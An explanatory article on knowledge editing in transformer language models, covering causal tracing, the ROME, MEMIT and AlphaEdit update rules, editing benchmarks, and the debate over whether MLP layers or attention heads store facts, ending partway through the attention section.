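# Editing facts in language models: attention heads that extract them versus MLP layers that store them

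## How a language model recalls a fact and how an edit is judged

Knowledge editing methods change a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it. Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example that the Eiffel Tower (subject) is located in (relation) Paris (object). The edit replaces Paris, the original object, with New York, the new object. The practical purpose of editing is to correct errors and update outdated facts, such as the name of a prime minister. Tests mostly insert false statements, because if an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in New York, that answer almost certainly comes from the edit and not from the training data.

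Most editing methods change some of the model's weights, and those weights could be in either of the two kinds of component that help recall a fact. The feed-forward modules, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), appear to supply what the model has learned about a subject, and attention heads carry that information to the position where the model produces its answer.

### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J, the two older open models behind much of the early editing research. Every layer holds an attention module and an MLP, and each of these adds its output to the vector:

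$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a$ is the attention output and $m$ is the MLP output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. What a component adds to the stream stays there until a later component cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by an output matrix to get a score for each word in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. In the prompt "Eiffel Tower is located in", the final token is "in". Information that favors "Paris" therefore has to reach the stream at "in", although the subject, "Eiffel Tower", comes several tokens earlier.

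An MLP works on one token at a time. It consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ compares the incoming vector with thousands of learned patterns, $\sigma$ damps the weak matches, and $W_{\text{out}}$ converts the remaining activations into a vector that the module adds to the stream. Many researchers interpret this as a memory in which the intermediate activation $k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$ is a key and $v = W_{\text{out}}k$ is the value stored under it. At the token "Tower", the key would stand for something like "this is the Eiffel Tower" and the value for some of the tower's attributes. Newer models mostly use gated MLPs, which compute the key differently, but *MuEdit* (2026) notes that the step from key to value is the same, so the interpretation still applies. *Locating and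 Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole of $W_{\text{out}}$ as one associative memory, whereas earlier work had treated each neuron as a separate entry. The paper's editing method, ROME, changes that matrix in a single layer, and its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between tokens, and they move it only from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has many heads running in parallel. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head splits into two separable parts:

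$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\; W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The query-key part computes the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which determine how much token $i$ takes from each earlier token $j$. The output-value part, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from those tokens and in what form. For example, a head at "in" might put most of its attention on "Tower" (query-key) and copy the location but not the height or the architect (output-value). An editor can change either part. Editing an earlier MLP can also change the head's behavior without changing its parameters, because both parts take the residual stream as input and the edit changes that stream.

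### Causal tracing and the logit lens

Two procedures supply much of the evidence about where facts sit. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues developed, measures how much one internal activation contributes to an answer, and it takes three runs of the model on the same prompt. In the clean run, the experimenter saves every internal vector. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of the embeddings themselves, so that the model loses track of the subject and the probability of "Paris" falls. The restoration run keeps the noise but puts back a single saved vector, at one layer and one token, and lets the computation continue from there. The recovery is the indirect effect of that vector:

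$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{corrupted, one state restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Paris})$$

Suppose the noise cuts the probability of "Paris" from 60% to 5%, and restoring the layer-15 vector at "Tower" brings it back to 25%. The indirect effect of that vector is then 20 percentage points. Repeating this for every layer and token, and averaging over many facts, gives a map of indirect effects across the model. Meng and colleagues' map of GPT-2 XL pointed to middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, and ROME is based on this result.

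The map depends on the experimenter's choices. Restoring one layer often has little effect, so researchers tend to restore a window of adjacent layers together. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows how this can mislead, using models that generate text by gradual denoising instead of word by word. With windows of ten layers, the trace had two peaks, at layers 0–8 and 18–25, and MLPs dominated both. When layers were restored one at a time, the late peak split into many small contributions, none above about 0.03. A peak in a windowed trace may therefore be the sum of small effects scattered across layers rather than a sign of one specific site.

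The logit lens turns a vector from a middle layer into a ranking of the vocabulary. It passes the vector through the model's output layer as if it came from the last layer, skipping all the layers in between. This works tolerably on GPT-2 but badly on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. To fix this, they introduced the tuned lens, which trains a small linear correction for each layer and applies it before decoding. When someone uses the logit lens to look for traces of "Paris" in an edited model, finding "Paris" near the top of the ranking is informative. Its absence, especially in early layers, may only mean that the vector encodes the word in a form the output layer cannot decode.

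### Recall in three steps

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the most widely used account of how these parts work together. First, early MLPs add many attributes of the subject, such as Paris, France, iron and tourists, to the vector at the last subject token, "Tower". Then information about the relation, "is located in", reaches the final token. Last, attention heads in the upper layers use that relation to extract the attribute that completes the prompt and write it at the final token.

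The main support is an experiment that Geva and colleagues call attention knockout. They took about 1,200 prompts for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model answered correctly, and stopped the final token from attending to chosen earlier tokens. To do this, they set the corresponding entries to minus infinity before the softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, which made those weights zero. They blocked nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, since information blocked at one layer can pass through a neighboring one. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, and this drop came at earlier layers. That ordering is the evidence that the relation arrives before the attribute. Part of the 60%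 drop occurs because GPT-style models rely heavily on whatever token comes first in the text. When the experimenters left that token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%, but it still came at later layers than the drop from blocking the relation.

Geva and colleagues point out that causal tracing finds states that hold enough information to restore an answer, while knockout finds the routes the information travels.

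For the enrichment step, they applied the logit lens to the last subject token and measured what share of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share came close to half in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the top words included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. When they zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that token, the share fell by about 88% on average. Zeroing attention outputs there reduced it by less than 30%.

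For extraction, Geva and colleagues checked whether the eventual answer was the top word in any attention module's output at the final token. In GPT-2 XL this happened for 68.2% of prompts, against 31.3% for MLPs. Extraction by attention is therefore a strong tendency, but it was not visible for nearly a third of the model's correct answers. When it did occur, the answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's own vector, so the heads do more than pass along the subject's most prominent attribute. They also found some subject-attribute pairs in the heads' weights, which makes the distinction between storing and extracting facts less clear.

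### Three places to make an edit

An edit that changes the model's answer from Paris to New York could intervene at three points along this path. The storage site is an early or middle MLP at the last subject token, where the model seems to look up attributes. ROME and MEMIT edit this site. Early subject attention operates among the subject's own tokens in the first layers. It probably assembles the name. An MLP processes only one token's vector, so "Tower" could refer to a tower in London or Pisa until an attention head adds information from "Eiffel". The extraction site is a middle or late attention head at the final token, which moves the attribute from "Tower" to "in".

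Papers often call both early subject attention and the extraction heads "attention", which causes much confusion. The two act at different tokens and depths and have different functions, so evidence that one matters is only weak evidence about the other.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing and zeroing experiments on 17 models, including newer ones. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs at the last subject token mattered most, as before. In models built on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, restoring early attention at that same token also had large effects, and zeroing it left far fewer subject-related words among the model's top predictions. LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in the zeroing test, so the pattern does not divide neatly by model family. Choe and colleagues conclude that editors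 of Qwen-based models should target attention more than MLPs. Their evidence concerns early attention at the last subject token, so it does not support editing the extraction heads.

Whether early attention in Qwen holds facts is less certain than Choe and colleagues' wording suggests. Zeroing it would also keep an assembled subject name from reaching the MLPs, so the lookup would fail wherever the fact was stored. One of their tests, on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, fits this reading. They restored the clean state but held a single module at its corrupted value. Holding the most influential attention layer removed about 8% of the recovery, while holding the most influential MLP layer removed about 84%. They attribute the gap to information taking other routes around a blocked attention layer, which is possible. The diffusion-model experiments suggest that attention and MLPs work together. The first attention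 layer scored 0.24 alone, MLPs 1 to 8 scored 0.78, and the two combined scored 0.94, as one would expect if the MLPs look up a fact using what early attention has written.

### How researchers score an edit

A good edit changes the answer to the edited question however it is worded, updates whatever follows from the new answer, and leaves everything else unchanged. Each score measures one of these requirements. The first five prompts below come from Wang and colleagues.

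| Score | Test prompt after the edit | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Eiffel Tower is located in | New York is more probable than Paris |
| Paraphrase generalization | Eiffel Tower stands in | New York is more probable than Paris |
| Specificity: neighborhood | The Louvre Museum is located in | Paris is more probable than New York |
| Specificity: relation | The color of Eiffel Tower is | the true color is more probable than New York |
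| Specificity: distracting neighborhood | Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in | Paris is more probable than New York |
| Multi-hop accuracy | Who is the mayor of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | the model names the mayor of New York |

This form of efficacy is easy to satisfy. An edited model passes if it gives New York 2% and Paris 1%, even when the next word it produces is something else. Some papers therefore add a "magnitude", which is the probability of the new object or its lead over the original one. Others require the new object to be the model's top answer, so efficacy scores from different papers may not be comparable.

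The neighborhood test's prompt never mentions the edited subject, so the test can miss damage that appears only when the subject is present. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) addressed this by placing the edited sentence in front of each neighborhood prompt, the distracting version in the table. On the plain test, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 0.79 against 0.83 for the unedited model, which suggests almost no damage. With the edited sentence in front, ROME's score fell to 0.33. The unedited model also dropped, to 0.63, so part of the fall comes from the distraction itself, and the edit accounts for the remaining gap of 0.30. The relation test also keeps the edited subject in the prompt, but tests a different fact about it. Wang and colleagues added it after noticing that edited models would give "New York" as the tower's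 color. These two tests matter most for the dispute over attention, because a head at the final token can fetch the edited object only if the edited subject is in the prompt.

The abbreviation "RS" stands for the relation score in Wang and colleagues' tables, for the consistency of generated text in Meng and colleagues' tables, and for relation specificity in the RippleEdits benchmark.

### What the benchmarks test

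Four datasets recur in this literature. The oldest and easiest is zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction. In the version Meng and colleagues used, each record contains a question, a rewording of it, and one unrelated fact. The unrelated fact can be about anything, so testing it seldom reveals damage from an edit. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 on the unrelated facts, and every editing method they tried scored between 23.2 and 24.9.

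Meng and colleagues built CounterFact in response. It contains 21,919 false statements to which the model initially assigns low probability, along with rewordings and neighboring subjects that share the original object. The efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores above come from CounterFact, which is far more sensitive than zsRE. There, plain fine-tuning cut GPT-2 XL's neighborhood score from 78.1 to 40.4, although it had looked harmless on zsRE, with a score of 23.2.

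*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits that tests whether each edit has the right effect on related facts. Its test questions stay within two steps of the edited fact and fall under six criteria. Logical generalization covers direct implications, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in the United States if an edit moves it to New York. Two composition criteria combine the edit with another fact, either one about the new object (the mayor of the tower's city) or one that leads to the subject (the city where the centerpiece of the 1889 World's Fair stands). Subject aliasing checks that the edit holds for "La Tour Eiffel". Relation specificity checks that the tower's architect stays the same. Preservation applies only to relations that can have several objects. For example, giving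 the musician Prince a new sibling should not erase the ones he had. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still uses the benchmark, but merges the two composition criteria into one "reasoning" score and reports preservation under the name "forgetfulness".

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on chains of facts, with 9,218 counterfactual questions of two to four steps and 1,868 based on real changes in the world. It includes only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could already recall, so a failure after editing is unlikely to come from ignorance of the other links. The scoring is lenient, since a model needs to answer only one of three wordings of each question correctly. The position of the edited fact in the chain also matters, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop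 Questions* (2026) separates 240 two-step questions that need it first from 359 that need it second. In the World's Fair question, the edited fact comes second and the words "Eiffel Tower" never appear, so the prompt has no last subject token for a ROME-style edit to act on.

Older MQuAKE results need careful interpretation. Most papers use a 3,000-question subset, and *DeepEdit* (2024) found that for 998 of those questions, edits belonging to other questions made the official answer wrong. Zhong and colleagues released a corrected subset in September 2024. The flaw affects experiments that apply many questions' edits at once, but not those that apply one question's edits at a time.

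## The view that facts sit in middle-layer MLPs and should be changed there

The oldest position on where to edit comes from Meng and colleagues, who published it with ROME in 2022. They took the key-value reading of $W_{\text{out}}$ literally. The subject supplies the key, successive middle layers return values that add up at the last subject token, and attention in the upper layers only copies the sum to the final token. On this view, an editor who wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in New York should rewrite the value stored under "Eiffel Tower" and leave the attention heads unchanged.

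Meng and colleagues also conjectured that the exact layer matters little. If the outputs of the middle layers simply add up, any one of those layers could store any fact, and an editor needs to change only one. Mainstream locate-then-edit methods still edit this matrix, according to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

### What causal tracing found in GPT-2 XL

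Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The model gave the right object an average probability of 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject cut this to 8.5%, leaving a gap of about 18.6 percentage points for restored activations to close.

| Restored activation | Token | Layers | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | last subject token | 15 | 8.7 points |
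| MLP outputs | last subject token | ten, centered on 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs | last subject token | ten | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs | final token | ten, centered on 32 | about 8 points |

At the subject, MLPs had roughly four times the effect of attention, but attention at the final token had an even larger effect. Meng and colleagues considered this late site unsurprising, because the model assembles its prediction there, and they concentrated on the early one. In the trace, restoring activations at either site brought back the answer. Calling the early site storage and the late one transport is an interpretation that the effect sizes neither confirm nor rule out.

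A further experiment supports that interpretation better. Meng and colleagues again restored a clean residual vector at the last subject token, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one in the higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention at the same token produced no such difference between layers. The natural explanation is that a low-layer vector identifies the subject but has little effect until the MLPs use it to retrieve information about the subject, whereas a higher-layer vector already contains that information.

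Some individual cases differ from the average. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Electric", although ROME would act on the last token of each name. Early attention at the last subject token also had a more visible effect in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention might hold part of the facts in these models, or that a model with fewer layers might have to assemble the subject's name in just one or two layers.

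### How ROME rewrites one fact

ROME edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the center of the MLP effect. It first needs the key, which is the activation between the MLP's two matrices at the last subject token. That activation varies with whatever text comes before the subject, so ROME places short random texts $x_j$ in front of the subject $s$ and averages the results:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

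The implementation uses 20 such prefixes, each five or ten tokens long. Without them, ROME's overall score on CounterFact (the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase generalization and neighborhood specificity) fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

Next, ROME looks for a value that makes the model give the new object $o^*$. It replaces the MLP's output $m$ at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$ and improves $z$ by gradient descent:

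$$v_* = \arg\min_z\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}(o^* \mid x_j + p)\; +\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{m:=z}(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

The first term raises the probability of "New York" after the prompt $p$, "Eiffel Tower is located in". The second keeps the model's predictions after $p'$, "Eiffel Tower is a", close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights.

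Last, ROME computes a new matrix $\hat W$ that maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ and disturbs the existing keys $K$ and values $V$ as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The derivation assumes that training already made the old matrix $W$ the best least-squares fit, which means that $WKK^T = VK^T$. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

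$$\hat W KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C = KK^T$, leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Solving for $\hat W$ and choosing $\Lambda$ to satisfy the constraint yields the update:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The correction is one column multiplied by one row, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Nobody can list all the keys a model uses, so ROME estimates $C$ from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text, up to a scale factor that cancels. An edit takes about two seconds on a single GPU.

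### Why similar keys inherit the edit

A small example shows what the update does to other keys. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that every key initially maps to itself. The edited key is $(1,0)$ and its new value is $(0,2)$. The correction to the output is the difference between the new and old values, $(0,2) - (1,0) = (-1,2)$, and the edited matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

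Now take a second key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, that nobody meant to edit. It used to map to $(0.6, 0.8)$ and now maps to $(0, 2)$, the new value. In general, a key $k$ receives the fraction $\alpha(k)$ of the correction:

$$\hat W k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* calls this fraction the trigger strength. Here it is 0.6, so the output becomes $(0.6,0.8) + 0.6\,(-1,2) = (0,2)$. This equals the new value only by coincidence, but any key with a trigger strength of 0.6 gets 60% of the correction. The key $(0,1)$, which is at right angles to the edited one, has a trigger strength of zero, so its output does not change.

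The formula does not distinguish another mention of the same subject from a different subject, so paraphrase generalization and unwanted spread come from the same property of the matrix. If $(0.6,0.8)$ is the key for "Eiffel Tower" in an unfamiliar context, the edit has generalized as intended, but if it is the key for the Louvre Museum, the edit has spread to a building whose location should still be Paris.

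The matrix $C$ offers some protection because it makes ROME avoid writing along directions that many keys share. Suppose the two coordinates tend to be active together in ordinary text, so that $C$ has off-diagonal entries of 0.5 instead of zero. The trigger strength of $(0.6,0.8)$ then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and its output becomes $(0.4, 1.2)$. Measurements on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, suggest that real keys can separate well. The average trigger strength was about 0.61 for paraphrases of edited facts and 0.03 for prompts about other subjects, though the two figures come from different datasets.

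In left-to-right models, the vector at "Tower" cannot contain anything from later words, so "Eiffel Tower is located in", "Eiffel Tower stands in" and "Eiffel Tower was designed by" all produce exactly the same key. The key identifies the subject but not the relation, so the new value appears in the residual stream for every such question about the tower. The layers above determine whether the model then answers "New York".

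### The new value depends on the existing attention heads

The search for $v_*$ backpropagates an error through the layers above the edited one, with their weights frozen. The error is measured at the final token, while the trial vector sits at the last subject token. Attention is the only route between tokens, so every gradient that reaches the trial vector has passed through attention heads. The search therefore finds a vector that makes the existing heads deliver "New York", though that vector may also encode other things.

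The vector that ROME finds need not resemble the one the model would have formed if it had learned the fact in training. It could supply a location for the attention heads to copy. It could also draw more attention to the subject, because attention weights are computed from the residual stream too, and this kind of attention drift does occur after edits. A successful ROME edit shows that an MLP's output at the subject can control the answer. It is weaker evidence that the old answer came from the same matrix, because the search might find a vector that works regardless of where the model had stored "Paris".

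Text generated by edited models shows that an edit can change more than the intended fact. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, its output included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings, a sensible consequence. After they edited it to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one continuation described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. They call the second kind of change essence drift. The "is a" term in the search is meant to prevent it, but a single prompt constrains only a small part of what a model associates with a subject.

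On CounterFact, ROME nevertheless did much better than the alternatives of its time. For GPT-2 XL it scored 96.4 on paraphrases and 75.4 on neighborhood prompts, the latter less than three points below the unedited model. Plain fine-tuning reached 87.9 on paraphrases, but with the heavy neighborhood damage already described. A version that limited the size of each weight change scored 48.7 on paraphrases and 70.3 on neighborhood prompts. Both fine-tuning baselines also changed MLP weights in a single layer, so ROME's lead over them is evidence about how to compute an update, but little evidence about whether MLPs are a better site than attention.

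Meng and colleagues relied on different experiments to choose where to edit. They applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token and found that it worked best at the last subject token, with generalization peaking at layer 18. They also tried editing late attention modules and reported "regurgitation", in which the model repeated the new object without any deeper change to the fact. They took the agreement between the best editing layers and the causal trace as confirmation of the theory, though researchers have since disputed, based on later tests, whether tracing predicts where edits succeed.

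### From one edit to thousands

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits many facts together, whereas ROME edits one at a time. In GPT-J, MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it searches for a target vector for the residual stream at layer 8, again through the frozen layers above. It then edits the layers from the bottom up, with layer 3 contributing one sixth of the required change, layer 4 one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step because a change in one layer alters the keys in the next.

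Within a layer, MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with a compromise between new and old associations. If $K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts and $R$ the gaps between their desired and current outputs, the update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (\lambda C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on existing knowledge. In the two-dimensional example with $\lambda = 1$, the key $(1,0)$ would move only halfway to its new value, to $(0.5, 1)$. A smaller $\lambda$ would bring it closer and give other keys less protection.

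MEMIT scaled much better than ROME. After MEMIT made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new object as its top answer for 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of the paraphrases. When ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row, the figures were 21.0% and 19.6%.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) gives reason to doubt that a fact originally occupied six layers just because an edit to it is spread over six. The paper compares MEMIT's formula, without its spreading procedure, with a stabilized version of ROME on single edits to one layer. The overall scores were 89.5 and 89.6 on GPT-2 XL, and 92.3 for both on GPT-J. Editing one layer was also enough for batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, but only 256 in Llama-2-7B. For larger batches, spreading helped the two GPT models but not Llama-2. Spreading seems mainly to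 add capacity, which fits the original conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects old facts more strictly. It collects 100,000 keys for knowledge that should be kept and finds their null space, the directions in which those keys have almost no extent. It then projects each update onto those directions with a matrix $P$, so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$ for the protected keys $K_0$. In the running example, protecting $(0.6,0.8)$ and still requiring an exact edit would give a matrix with rows $(0, 0.75)$ and $(2, -0.5)$. This maps $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$ as before but returns $(0.6,0.8)$ unchanged, which is right only if the second key belongs to the Louvre rather than the Eiffel Tower.

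Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to Llama-3-8B. Their method, AlphaEdit, had an efficacy score of 98.9, compared with 65.7 for MEMIT, and a neighborhood score of 67.9, compared with 51.6. The unedited model's neighborhood score was 89.5, so AlphaEdit still lowered it by more than 20 points, despite a proof that preserved knowledge stays intact. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and in practice the method treats directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 as empty, even if the eigenvalues are not exactly zero.

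MLP edits still cause problems when many are made in sequence. Liu and colleagues show that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are all special cases of one objective, differing in how heavily they weight new facts against old ones. In their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit deteriorated sharply after about 2,000 sequential edits, while editing 10,000 facts jointly still worked. They attribute the difference to how updates accumulate. The upper bound on the weights' size grows linearly with the number of edits for MEMIT and logarithmically for AlphaEdit, but does not grow for a sequential method that reproduces the joint solution. Joint editing changes the same matrices, so this deterioration is not an argument against editing MLPs.

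### Repetitions on newer models

The original results came from older models, GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021). In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) repeated the tracing on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and on two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. In all four they found the same two sites as the earlier work: early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, and upper-layer attention where the model produces the answer. Qwen2.5 and Dream, which was built from Qwen2.5's weights, also showed a contribution from early attention. That agrees with Choe and colleagues' finding for Qwen models, but the MLP site remained the primary one in Park and Jo's traces.

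The editing methods have transferred less evenly. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores on the original models and tested it on five others, with 2,000 edits each. On CounterFact, efficacy reached 99.8 on Qwen2.5-3B, 97.5 on Llama-3.2-3B and 91.7 on Llama-3.2-1B, but it was 48.9 on Phi-3 and 45.3 on Gemma-2-2B, about what guessing between the old and new objects would give.

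The failures on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 have different implications. Phi-3 already preferred the false object 46% of the time before any edit, so the test hardly measured its knowledge. Gemma-2 did prefer the true objects beforehand, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the edits failed because it normalizes each MLP's output. The update formula assumes that this output goes straight into the residual stream, but the normalization step rescales it first. If they are right, the facts may still be in Gemma-2's MLPs, but the standard formula targets the wrong output.

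They also tested longer sequences of edits on four models, and efficacy fell to 48–49% on all of them by 5,000 edits. GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits. They could not explain this recovery, which may be an artifact of the evaluation. The models often generated incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, although a fault in the released code may be partly responsible. All of these newer tests use open models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

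### The argument from diffusion models for leaving attention untouched

Diffusion language models are a demanding test of this view because every token can attend to every other, including later ones. The subject's vector can therefore contain information about the relation even when the relation comes after the subject. Park and Jo nevertheless found that MEMIT worked best at the last subject token in both LLaDA and Dream.

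New objects several tokens long caused a different problem. With four-token objects, MEMIT's efficacy was 89% on Llama-3 but 27% on LLaDA. LLaDA is a diffusion model and fills in such an answer over several steps, but the search for the new value had considered only the first step, when the whole answer is still hidden. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the search, LLaDA's efficacy rose to 73%, with no change to the edited layers or the update formula. The edited layers had been adequate, but the original value suited only a fully hidden answer.

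*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* argues explicitly for editing only MLPs, based on how the key forms in these models. The experimenters restricted what subject tokens could attend to in LLaDA's first layer. That attention layer kept 84% of its causal effect when the subject could attend only to the words of the relation, compared with 21% when subject tokens could attend only to one another. The first layer therefore mixes the wording of the question into the subject's vector before the MLPs look up the fact. "Is located in" and "stands in" produce different keys, so an edit fitted to one wording may respond only weakly to another.

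The paper addresses this in the MLP, by fitting the edit to a wider range of keys. It leaves attention unchanged rather than making different wordings produce the same key, because the same routing serves every query about the fact. Its method, Multi-View Edit, hides different parts of the relation, averages the resulting keys, and searches for one value that works for all of them. On CounterFact, this raised the paraphrase score from 72.1 to 99.2 on Dream and from 53.7 to 67.9 on LLaDA, compared with an edit fitted to the full wording alone.

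Reversed questions, which give the object and ask for the subject, needed a separate key. On LLaDA, an edit in the forward direction left accuracy on these questions at 22.5%, about the same as without editing. Adding a second key at the object raised accuracy to 42.0%, and also averaging over partly hidden wordings raised it to 63.2%. Meng and colleagues had noted the same one-way behavior in ROME, where changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

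These results show that an MLP edit can change the answers to many more questions once it covers the right keys. The case against editing attention is less direct, because the experiments compare ways of changing MLPs and do not test an attention edit. The routing in question is also early subject attention, though a similar worry applies to extraction heads. A head that fetches locations presumably does so for both the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower, so changing its weights for one could affect the other. How serious that risk is depends on how narrowly an edit can change a head, which only experiments on attention weights can measure.

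## The view that attention modules hold facts as well

MLP edits can succeed even if the model also stores facts elsewhere. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), which constructs MLPs that store facts efficiently, treats the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that MLPs are "a locus" of factual storage, which leaves room for another. A head's output-value matrix, like the MLP's $W_{\text{out}}$, is a fixed set of weights that turns one vector into another, so it could store an association such as Eiffel Tower–Paris instead of copying it from the subject. Researchers have looked for facts both in extraction heads and in early attention at the subject.

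### Associations in the weights of extraction heads

Geva and colleagues read the output-value matrices in terms of words. They passed the embedding $e_s$ of a word $s$ through a head's matrix and compared the result with the embedding $e_t$ of every word in the vocabulary:

$$G_{s,t} = e_t^{T}\, W_O W_V\, e_s$$

A high score means the head promotes $t$ when it attends to $s$. They applied this test to every extraction event, meaning every case where an attention module had ranked the answer first. An event counted as a match if some head ranked the answer among its ten highest-scoring words for one of the subject's tokens. They found a match for 30.2% of events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. Both vocabularies have about 50,000 entries, so a given word has about a 1-in-5,000 chance of landing in the top ten by chance for any one head and subject token.

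In GPT-2 XL, the matches involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their strongest entries covered hundreds of associations, including Korean–Seoul and Norwegian–Oslo. Geva and colleagues conclude that attention parameters encode facts, contrary to the common belief that only MLPs do.

Some of these entries are general associations rather than facts about a specific subject. One head links "van" to Amsterdam, which is the right answer for Philippus van Limborch but would be a sensible guess for anyone with a Dutch name, so the link requires no information about Limborch himself. The method found no match for well over half of the extraction events.

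Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the method to whole relations. They scored each head by the share of known pairs, such as France–Paris, for which the second word ranked near the top of the first word's row, and counted the head as implementing the relation if that share reached 15%. They tested 20 relations in six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B, without running any text through the models.

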